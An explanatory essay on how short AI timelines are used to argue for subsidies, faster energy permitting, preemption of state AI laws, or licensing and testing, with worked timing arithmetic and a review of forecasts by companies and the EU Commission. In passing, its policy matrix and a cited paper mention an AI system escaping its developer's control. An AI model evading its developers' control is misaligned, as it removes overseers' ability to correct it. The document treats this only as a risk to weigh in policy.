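# Short AI timelines as an argument for subsidies, energy permitting and lighter or stricter regulation

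## Background: the requests, the forecasts and who decides

Short AI timelines are forecasts that artificial intelligence able to do most expert work will arrive within about five years. AI companies, and the politicians and investors who agree with them, have used these forecasts to argue for changes in policy, mostly in the United States. They usually argue that such AI will soon matter enormously to the economy and national security, that China may build it first, and that the government must therefore act now. People who accept this argument disagree about what the government should do. Some want tax incentives, faster access to electricity and relief from state regulation. Others want compulsory testing, or a legal power to stop a dangerous model. Some companies have asked for both kinds of measure.

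These companies are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models) and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind).

### What the forecasts predict

Transformative AI means AI that can do most expert intellectual work, with effects on the economy and security comparable to those of an industrial revolution. A program that drafts emails or summarizes contracts falls well short. A system that could run a drug company's research from first hypothesis to trial design, and do as well in engineering, law and software, would qualify once firms used it widely enough to change the economy. Companies mostly call it "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or "powerful AI", but they do not all set the same threshold, so two executives who both predict AGI by 2028 may be predicting different things.

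A timeline is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Someone who said in 2025 that it would probably exist by 2028 had a short timeline, and someone who said 2050 had a long one. Many bullish predictions about AI are not timelines. For example, Anthropic told the White House in March 2025 that the year would probably bring the first "more visible, large-scale economic effects" of AI, according to a roundup by the law and policy site Just Security. A reader could agree and still expect transformative AI to be decades away.

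The claim that the country is in an AI race is also separate from the forecast of short timelines, since someone can believe either one without the other. In his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Donald Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. In the same sentence he placed it "in the earliest days of this technological revolution", and he gave no date for transformative AI anywhere in the order.

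### Why frontier AI needs so much electricity

A frontier model comes out of a training run, in which many thousands of specialized chips adjust the model's internal numbers for weeks or months. Some arithmetic gives the scale. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A typical AI chip of 2023 or 2024 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, reaching the bill's threshold would take

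10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

Each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. So the run needs about 45 megawatts day and night, about as much as nearly 40,000 American homes use on average.

That threshold is a minimum. Newer chips draw around two kilowatts each in total, and developers now install hundreds of thousands of them. Half a million need one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so they mostly sit close together, and a developer cannot easily spread the load to wherever the country has spare capacity. Answering users also takes electricity, and that demand continues after training has finished.

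### Four kinds of request

In February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public for ideas for a national AI plan. Early versions of all four kinds of request appear in the replies, which were due by 15 March. (The companies also asked for changes to export controls and copyright law, which are separate subjects.)

Government financial support can be a grant, a tax credit, a loan guarantee or a contract. OpenAI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed special zones where tax incentives would draw private investment into data centers and transmission lines. Google wanted consistent federal and state incentives for improving the grid and for advanced power generation. OpenAI also described the federal government's use of AI as "unacceptably low"; using more would also make the government a bigger customer.

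The big developers largely agreed on power and permits. OpenAI's proposed zones would have offered faster permits and partial exemptions from the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 additional GW for the AI industry by 2027, about half the combined capacity of all US nuclear plants. It warned that without reliable, cheap power, American developers might move their training to authoritarian countries and expose their technology to theft or coercion.

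Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, asked for relief from state AI laws. In 2025 alone, all 50 states introduced AI legislation and 38 enacted some, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). The companies complained that a patchwork of state rules slows them down. Some members of Congress tie this complaint to the race with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against regulating the country into "falling behind China", in a statement included in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026).

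The legal tool for this is preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, traces it to the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find preemption implied because federal rules fill the whole field (as in nuclear safety), because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

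In this debate, a moratorium is a ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. It is a kind of preemption, but it need not replace the state rules it suspends with federal ones. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium in 2025. A narrower House draft of June 2026 would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

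Companies also want regulatory forbearance from the federal government itself, meaning that it chooses not to make or enforce rules it could impose. In January 2025, for example, Trump rolled back the Biden administration's minimum safeguards for AI uses that could threaten public safety or people's rights. Around the start of June 2026, he ordered federal reviews of new frontier models but made them voluntary, according to Roll Call.

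The fourth request is for stricter regulation through licensing, which would require a developer to get official approval before it trains or releases a model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" to senators in May 2023, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Cheddar's *ChatGPT's chief testifies before Congress, calls for new agency* reported that the agency he had in mind would license the most powerful systems and could "take that license away". When he returned to the Senate two years later, Fortune (2025) called his message "worlds away" from the first.

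Mandatory testing is less demanding for developers than licensing, because outsiders have to evaluate the model but the developer may not need permission to go ahead. The FRONTIER Act is closer to mandatory testing, since the Commerce Department would license the outside verifiers, not the developers. However, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

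Anthropic has been the most consistent in asking for testing. In March 2025 it asked the government to keep the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, and establish it in law. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further, proposing mandatory risk assessments and a government power to block training or releases. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) also reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, responded by calling the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate, in this case by imposing costs that large companies can afford but startups cannot.

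### Who decides

Many of these requests need Congress to act. Only Congress can appropriate money, write a tax credit, create a licensing agency or preempt state law by statute. It has moved slowly. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, but by 2 December 2026 VandeHei and Allen could point to no new law since the industry's calls for oversight in September. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

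The White House can act faster but has narrower powers. An executive order gives federal officials instructions from the president, but it cannot by itself repeal a state law. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, and Ropes & Gray point out that the December 2025 order is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized, so it has no preemptive force of its own. Bullock was writing about a leaked draft and Ropes & Gray about the final text. Companies still have to obey a state's AI law unless a court invalidates it or the state changes it.

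That leaves a president with indirect means, and Trump's order uses several. It directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states, tells the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, and has two advisers draft a preemption bill for Congress. The advisers may not propose overriding state laws on child safety, and they may not propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure except through general permitting reforms. The administration wants one national AI rulebook, but it has left much of data center regulation to the states.

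No single authority is in charge of electricity. If a company wants to build a one-gigawatt data center, a city council or county board decides whether zoning allows it on the chosen land. The local utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load and what upgrades they would need. (Interconnection is the approval and equipment that join a data center or power plant to the grid.) For most private utilities, a state commission approves the rates, which determine how the company and other customers split the cost of the upgrades. In many states, the commission or another state agency also approves new power plants and transmission routes. The company could avoid some of the wait by putting its own gas turbines next to the building, but it would still need an air permit, usually from the state.

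The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is an independent agency whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It regulates interstate transmission, wholesale power sales, and the terms on which power plants join the interstate grid. It does not set household rates or overrule zoning boards, and the only power plants it licenses are hydroelectric dams. Federal and state officials have disputed whether it can also set the terms for very large customers that connect directly to interstate lines, as a big data center might. Most of Texas has its own grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

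The president can offer federal land for data centers and speed up federal permits, but he has no authority over a county that refuses to rezone land for them.

### Chronology

- **16 May 2023:** Altman proposes licensing and testing of the most powerful models to a Senate hearing.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others send the White House their proposals for a national AI plan.
- **July 2025:** The Senate votes 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
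- **July 2025:** The White House issues America's AI Action Plan.
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- **4 June 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- **23 July 2026:** Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduce the FRONTIER Act in the House.
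- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slowdown in frontier AI, and Altman agrees within hours.
- **29 September 2026:** The leading developers sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win control of both the House and the Senate, as reported by Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*.

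## The argument step by step, and the timing test it must pass

Companies and their allies often skip steps between a short timeline and the policy they want. With the steps filled in, the argument from the race with China has six premises:

1. Transformative AI will arrive soon.
2. The first country to have it will gain a lasting advantage.
3. China could be first.
4. A particular bottleneck (power, money or rules) will decide who is first.
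5. The requested measure will loosen that bottleneck in time.
6. The measure will cost less than the loss it helps to avoid.

If all six are true, the government should adopt the measure now. The first is the imminence premise, and the second and third make up the race premise.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the case for racing but reconstructs it from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else; a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some rival is already racing or probably will. Someone could accept all four and still oppose a tax credit for data centers, because none of them implies that data centers are short of money. Premises 4 to 6 have to link these assumptions to such a policy.

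The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, came close to stating the whole argument in its reply to the White House's 2025 request for ideas. It cited forecasts of a weak form of AGI as early as 2026 and a strong one in 2030. It expected AI to give the leading nations "decisive geopolitical advantages" and said the United States must not come second to China. It named power generation and the regulation of physical industry as bottlenecks urgent enough to justify emergency powers and exemptions from environmental laws. But its list of energy measures gave no dates for when they would add power, so the argument lacked premise 5.

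Policymakers can act on the premises without being certain of them, but the uncertainty compounds. Someone who thinks each of the first five is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should think all five together only about 33% likely (0.8⁵). A one-in-three chance can still justify an expensive measure if the loss would be large enough. But an existential loss is so large that it could justify almost any measure, which makes the argument hard to limit. A critique in Lawfare warned that leaders who expect a few years to settle an existential contest could "rationalize almost anything" to win it. One safeguard is to ask how much a particular measure changes the odds. If faster permits cut the chance of losing from 30% to 29%, they are worth 1% of the loss, however large it is, and some other measure might achieve more for the same price.

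Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough note from the research group Forethought, compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. If that happens by the end of 2027, according to the note, one of today's leading American laboratories will probably build transformative AI first. If it happens by 2035, the United States is still the favorite but China has a substantial chance, and by 2045 the two are about level. So anyone who argues both that AI is two years away and that China could win has to explain how China would get ahead so quickly, perhaps because Chinese developers are already close enough or because they might steal American models.

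### *Situational Awareness*

The fullest early version of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, by the end of the decade. He extrapolated from the computing power used in training, which was roughly tripling every year, and from better algorithms, which were roughly tripling what developers got from each unit of computing power. Together these make a tenfold gain a year, before counting the improvements that turn a chatbot into an agent able to work alone. He expected AI systems to then automate AI research and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less.

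He supported premise 2 with the example of the Gulf War. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that the American-led coalition had a 20-to-30-year technological lead over Iraq. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 of its own dead and at least 20,000 Iraqi dead. He argued that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. He thought China was behind but could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms.

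Aschenbrenner saw electricity as the main bottleneck. The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* projected that the largest training site would need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, which is more than a fifth of US electricity production. He applied his own timing test to power plants. A nuclear plant takes a decade, he wrote, while an efficient gas plant takes about two years, so he favored gas even at the expense of climate commitments. He complained that permitting and environmental review stretched projects of a few years to a decade or more: "We don't have that kind of time." He wanted exemptions from environmental review, federal control of transmission permits, and federal power to override utility regulation and open up land.

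The weak step in the argument is from more power to an American lead, because it depends on preventing theft. If China can copy a finished American model, the electricity used to train it adds very little to that lead. Aschenbrenner recognized this and put securing the laboratories ahead of everything else. A government that granted every request for power could still lose the race he described if the laboratories were not secure.

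Aschenbrenner also had money at stake. After OpenAI fired him in April 2024, he founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to an Aalborg University course page. That is a reason to check his forecasts. Dubach did so in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, where the dated predictions looked more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

### What each request depends on most

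Requests for power and permits depend most on premise 5, because new plants and transmission lines take years. Even a generous law may come too late for the event that justified it.

The case for subsidies depends most on premise 4. A subsidy helps in the race only if developers would otherwise build less or later. Aschenbrenner doubted in 2024 that willingness to spend was the binding constraint, at least for training sites, because developers had the money and were looking for land, permits and power. A tax credit for a data center that a company would have built anyway raises its profits without adding computing power. Subsidizing a transmission line that no utility would finance alone is easier to justify.

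Relief from rules can take effect much faster, since an agency can stop enforcing a regulation within days, although Congress needs longer to preempt state laws. Premise 4 is again the hard one to establish, because advocates have to show that the rules slow frontier developers enough to change which country is first. A state requirement to license every large training run might slow them that much, but a state law on how employers use hiring software probably does not.

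The case for stricter regulation keeps premise 1 and adds the premise that transformative AI could badly harm the country that builds it. Its supporters have most trouble with premise 6 because testing takes time. They have to argue that the reduction in danger justifies a delay of some weeks or months, even with a rival close behind.

### Will the measure take effect in time?

Premise 5 can be tested against a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. The chance that the measure takes effect first is 100% minus the forecast's probability that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of the measure's lead time.

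The figures below are illustrative and don't come from an actual forecast. The main timeline gives a 30% chance of arrival within two years, 60% within five and 85% within twelve. For comparison, the shorter timeline gives 50%, 80% and 95% over the same periods.

| Lead time of the measure | Chance that AI arrives first | Chance that the measure takes effect first | The same chance under the shorter forecast |
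|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| 5 years | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 12 years | 85% | 15% | 5% |

The shorter forecast lowers every measure's chance of being ready in time, and the proportional drop is larger for slower measures. The two-year measure keeps about five-sevenths of its original chance, the five-year measure half and the twelve-year measure a third. A company that shortens its timeline therefore weakens its own case for a new reactor, at least as a way to win the race.

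The same arithmetic shows that "act now" is a better argument for quick measures than for slow ones. If the risk of arrival in the main forecast is spread evenly between the second year and the fifth, each year in that stretch adds ten percentage points. Delaying the two-year measure by a year would then lower its chance of being ready in time from 70% to 60%. Delaying the five-year measure by a year would lower its chance by only about four points, because more of the risk falls before it could be ready anyway.

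Real forecasts give a similar pattern. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), a Forethought essay, breaks down by presidential term the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after. By those numbers, a power line has a 72% chance of being in time if it opens in January 2029, 37% if it opens in January 2033 and 24% if it opens in January 2037.

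Toby Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, and concludes that a five-year project keeps 80% of the value it would have had without that risk. So a five-year grid project looks better to Ord than to Kokotajlo, even though Kokotajlo expects AI sooner.

The test is also lenient. A power plant that opens a week before transformative AI arrives would pass, but it would be too late to help train that AI, because a developer needs months to install chips and complete a run. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic (2025) expected powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and projected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. On that forecast, new power had to be running within about two years to help train the first such model. Some of the company's requests, such as using federal land for data centers, could plausibly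 have worked that fast, while others look slower. A separate set of Anthropic infrastructure proposals combined land leases and quicker environmental reviews with nuclear permitting and national transmission corridors. Each item in such a package has to be tested separately, and actual construction times vary widely.

Stricter regulation must also pass the timing test. A licensing agency would need a statute, a budget, technical staff and rules that survive in court. If that took five years, it would have the same 40% chance of passing under the main forecast as a five-year transmission project. Supporters of licensing who expect short timelines therefore have reason to prefer measures that an existing agency can start within months.

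### Why power might matter after arrival

Advocates of slow projects reasonably reply that transformative AI will still need electricity after it arrives. Anthropic made this point in its submission, and Aschenbrenner thought having the most computing power would probably "still really matter" after AGI. A country that can run a million copies of an AI researcher will presumably get more from the technology than one that can run a thousand. On this view, a plant that opens in year twelve is still useful in the 85% of cases where AI arrives before it.

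But the reply changes premise 2. If a plant that opens in 2038 can still affect which country comes out ahead, then arriving first in 2028 did not settle the contest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly point out that the word "race" implies a finish line. They note that there is no GDP race, and that a country that falls behind may catch up if there is no decisive advantage at the end.

A long contest can still justify a great deal of building. It may suit China better, since Forethought's note suggests that a later transition would depend more on producing chips at scale, which China might do faster. But a long contest cannot easily justify emergency treatment. A year of environmental review might lose a sprint, whereas in a contest that lasts decades it loses roughly a year of the plant's output, which officials can weigh against polluted air or higher bills in the usual way. An advocate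 who cites a sprint to skip the review and a long contest to defend a twelve-year project is relying on two different versions of premise 2.

In an intermediate version of the argument, the leader's economy may grow so fast after AI arrives that the benefits of early electricity compound, while electricity added later matters less and less. Aschenbrenner expected something like this, with robot factories building more robot factories. The position is coherent, but its supporters need to estimate how quickly a project's value falls with delay. If it halved every two years, for example, a plant that opened four years after AI arrived would be worth a quarter as much as one that was ready at the time.

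### How one forecast supports opposite policies

Whether a government should speed up or slow down AI development depends on whether being first is decisive and whether the technology is dangerous to the country that builds it. Neither can be inferred from a forecast that AI will arrive soon.

| | Safe for its builder | Dangerous to its builder |
|---|---|---|
| **Being first is decisive** | Race: speed up power and permits, and drop rules that slow frontier developers. | Build a lead and spend part of it on safety, or negotiate limits with China. Test models in either case. |
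| **Being first is not decisive** | Treat AI like other industries, and judge each measure by its ordinary costs and benefits. | Test or license models, and slow down when the tests find danger. A rival's progress is a weak reason to take the risk. |

The case for racing with light rules belongs in the top left, so it holds only if the technology is reasonably safe for its builder, or at least if regulation would not make it safer. None of the six premises states this condition, but premise 6 depends on it, because an AI system escaping its developer's control would be one of the harms of going faster.

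Aschenbrenner belongs in the top right. He thought controlling superintelligence was an unsolved problem, and that the United States might have to pause for, say, six months at a critical moment, which it could do with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. He called hopes for an early safety treaty "fanciful", because either side could gain so much by breaking it, and wanted to offer China a deal only once American victory was clear. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) contrasts this kind of American-led project with the main alternative, a multilateral control regime that includes China, and argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

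In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) used game theory to model two countries that each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. Racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both countries by an amount C.

A simplified version shows how the two questions interact. Suppose two evenly matched countries would each win half the time if both paused, but either would be sure to win if it raced alone, barring a catastrophe. When the winner takes everything, a joint pause is worth 0.5 to each country and racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, where C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. Racing is then better only if C is below about 2.3. If the loser instead keeps half the benefits, the joint pause is worth 0.75 and the limit on C falls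 to about 0.7. So when being first is less decisive, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a pause worthwhile.

This assumes that the rival pauses as well. In the full model, two nearly tied countries will both race if they fear losing more than they fear catastrophe. Greater certainty that superintelligence is possible also encourages racing, so officials who present a short timeline as settled fact may help cause the race.

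Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a compatible result by ranking the outcomes. On the usual view, a country does best by racing alone and worst by being left behind, so each side races whatever the other does. But the lead gained by racing alone might not be decisive. If that makes racing alone no better than mutual restraint, racing is no longer the best choice in every case. They take no position on how to respond to a rival who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is unrealistic and that racing makes the other side more likely to race.

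In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take seriously the chance that AGI is only years away, and argue that racing toward it risks being overtaken, starting a war or losing control of the technology. They conclude that the United States should put safety first and avoid provoking China, which does not yet seem determined to race. Leonard Dung is an author of all three papers, so the papers are closer to one school of thought than to three independent findings.

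A company can consistently ask for both electric power and testing. Anthropic asked for both in 2025, and the Foundation for American Innovation combined its proposed environmental exemptions with compulsory disclosures by developers of the most advanced models. Both positions make sense in the top right of the table, where a country wants to be ahead and to know what it has built.

### When the forecast is wrong

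Governments will have to choose before they know which forecast is right. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor cannot plan as though it will stay quiet just because that is more likely. Waiting for certainty is no better, because only crude responses will be left by then.

Mistakes do less damage when the government can undo them, so the harder a measure is to reverse, the more confidence in the forecast it requires. Suppose the government hires extra staff to speed up permit reviews and AI turns out to be fifteen years away. It has spent some money on wages, probably got some useful reviews in return, and can move the staff elsewhere. If it instead exempts a gas plant from environmental rules, the plant may run for decades, and any habitat it destroyed is lost. Other buyers might take the power, or ordinary customers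 might end up paying for capacity that nobody needs.

Inaction can also cause irreversible losses. A country might lose a lead that it never regains, or a developer might publish a dangerous model that nobody can recall. Both sides of the debate can therefore cite an irreversible loss, so a preference for reversible measures cannot settle the matter alone. It does help in choosing between two measures that would reduce the same danger by similar amounts.

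The effects of a policy can also outlast the policy. Ord's example is American export controls on AI chips, which may slow China if transformative AI comes soon. But by 2035, they could have given Chinese firms 13 years of extra incentive to build their own chip industry, and that industry would remain even if the controls were repealed.

An expiry date on a policy limits the cost if AI arrives later than forecast. If Congress commits to a subsidy of $10 billion a year for twelve years, it spends $120 billion whatever happens. With a five-year expiry, it spends $50 billion and then decides on the other $70 billion knowing whether AI arrived on schedule. The main illustrative forecast gives a 40% chance that it will not have. Supporters must then win a new vote to keep the money. But nobody will finance a thirty-year power plant on a five-year promise, so expiry dates suit enforcement pauses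 and tax credits for short-lived equipment better than large construction.

Timelines also affect how long a moratorium on state AI laws should last. If the risk is spread evenly between the dates in the main forecast, transformative AI has about a 40% chance of arriving within three years and about a 78% chance within ten. A ten-year ban like the one Congress considered in 2025 would probably still be in force when it arrived, which is when states might most want to respond. People who think AI is close therefore have more reason than others to want a short moratorium, or a federal law that puts other rules in place.

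A trigger delays a measure until some agreed evidence appears. Anthropic proposed one in its 2025 submission, under which the government would require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. It wanted the government to first build the capacity to gather that evidence. A trigger differs from merely waiting because the law, the staff and the test methods already exist when the evidence appears.

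Someone still has to define the evidence and measure it honestly, and developers whose products would meet the trigger have an interest in a high threshold. The trigger must also come early enough for the policy to take effect. A testing duty that an agency can enforce in three months needs three months' warning, but a transmission line that takes ten years to build needs a signal ten years before anyone uses the power.

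## The forecasts put before governments, and how they have held up

Officials have heard several versions of the claim that advanced AI is coming soon, only some of which included a date. The replies to the White House's 2025 request for ideas are the easiest to compare, because companies and think tanks wrote them in the same few weeks for the same readers.

Anthropic was the most specific. On 6 March 2025 it told the White House that "powerful AI" would have four properties:

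- intellectual ability at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering;
- the ability to use every interface that a person doing digital work can use, such as text, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet;
- the ability to work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification as a very capable employee would;
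- the ability to control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic gave three versions of the date, none with a probability. In the submission, it wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" and, more firmly but with a later deadline, that they "will be built during this Administration", which ends on 20 January 2029. In a summary on its website, it went further and wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. It attributed this to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, although Amodei had written there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. The company also cited its latest products, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, as evidence.

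OpenAI replied a week later. Its vice president for global affairs described the American AI industry as approaching AGI but did not say when it would get there (Lehane, 2025). He gave 2030 as the year by which the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us", a goal that does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Lehane did describe how fast AI was improving. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so if ten times the resources raises it one step, a hundred times raises it two. He added that the price of a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, and that computers now take one or two years to beat humans at a new benchmark, down from twenty. Predicting a date for AGI from these trends would also require an estimate of how many steps remain, which Lehane did not give.

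The Foundation for American Innovation took its two dates from other people's forecasts and defined the kind of AGI expected at each. The first, forecast for as early as 2026, could replace much of the mental work that people do at a computer. The second, "strong" AGI, forecast for 2030, would also have superhuman robots able to build a car from written instructions. The foundation acknowledged that experts disagree widely about how close and how severe the risks are, and recommended policies that would work in many scenarios.

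| Source | Claim | Date on which the claim fails if the AI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, submission | Powerful AI could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027 | None, because "could" allows for a later arrival |
| Anthropic, submission | Developers will build it during this administration | 20 January 2029 |
| Anthropic, website | The company expects it in late 2026 or early 2027 | Around mid-2027 |
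| Lehane | American developers are approaching AGI | None |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Forecasters expect strong AGI in 2030 | End of 2030 |

Officials can compare a dated forecast with the lead time for a new power line, and they can later check whether the forecast was right. They can do neither with an undated claim that the industry is approaching AGI, because it could go on approaching AGI for decades. Officials who receive such a claim could ask what the AI would be able to do, by when, and with what probability.

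Fortune (2025) reported in the same month that many researchers saw the executives' predictions as marketing spin, and noted that such predictions help justify enormous investments.

### Ursula von der Leyen and "next year"

A freedom of information request revealed the source of one official forecast in Europe. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was cautious at first, telling a Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that "some expect" models that approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, 2025). On 20 May, she said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year" (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

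*Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) reported that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. The Commission took about three months to answer. It cited its staff's professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025). The four were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal, and three chief executives: Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

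On 10 November, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement, as MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported. In a letter reproduced on the Czech blog *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), they wrote that she had relied on "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology". Within a week more than 200 people had signed the letter. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

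Neither side described the episode quite accurately. Von der Leyen said that AI would *approach* human reasoning, which is a vaguer and weaker claim than saying it would reach it. MLex summarized her remark as a prediction of human-level reasoning, and Combs's headline described it as being about superintelligence, which she did not mention. The Commission's defense doesn't fit her words either, because "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction about the next year.

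The scientists also named only the three executives and left out Bengio, who had no AI product to sell and is known for warning about AI's dangers. His inclusion weakens the charge that the forecast was pure marketing. Still, four people's opinions are a poor substitute for data, and better evidence existed. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, had published figures on how quickly the length of the tasks that models could finish was growing. RTÉ reported that the campaigners later complained to the European Ombudsman that at least one link in the Commission's reply came from ChatGPT. That suggests a hurried search for sources, although it doesn't make the sources wrong.

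The "next year" in von der Leyen's prediction is now ending, and the prediction looks much better than the scientists expected. They had stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. AI has since settled mathematical questions that the best human reasoners had failed to settle for decades. The scientists' complaint about the Commission's sources still stands, because a forecast can come true even if the person repeating it had no good grounds for it.

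Von der Leyen used the May prediction to argue for a more flexible EU budget, not to ask for AI funding, on the grounds that the EU had committed 90% of its current budget in advance and the flexible part was worth less than 4%. Her next example was floods and heatwaves, and the argument works just as well without AI. Later in the speech she proposed a European Competitiveness Fund for strategic sectors from AI to defense. The Commission's proposal of July 2025 would give that fund €234.3 billion for 2028 to 2034, including €51.5 billion for "Digital Leadership", according to the European Parliament. The Commission listed AI, quantum technology and very large AI computing centers among the fund's digital priorities. Under von der Leyen's forecast, AI would approach human reasoning more than a year before the fund starts in 2028.

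Her February forecast was more cautious, but it came with a more direct call for investment. In Paris she announced €50 billion for AI, on top of €150 billion that companies and investors had pledged. Her main reason was Europe's place in a "global race" that she said was far from over. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), two critics, one a fellow at the Irish council, argue that speculation about AGI had entered EU policy itself. They quote a plan in which the Commission expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". The quotation shows that officials had adopted the companies' language, but it is much harder to establish whether the EU would have spent less without it.

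### Anthropic's forecast in December 2026

The period Anthropic named in its submission has only just begun and runs to the end of 2027. So far, its forecast has come true in mathematics and parts of computer science, and largely come true for digital work. It is furthest from coming true in biology and the physical world.

AI has produced mathematical results that would put a human mathematician in line for the field's highest prizes. In papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The model constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, which the conjecture had ruled out, with a proof of the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In October OpenAI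 had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard optimization problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote about it in *The Mathocalypse*. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

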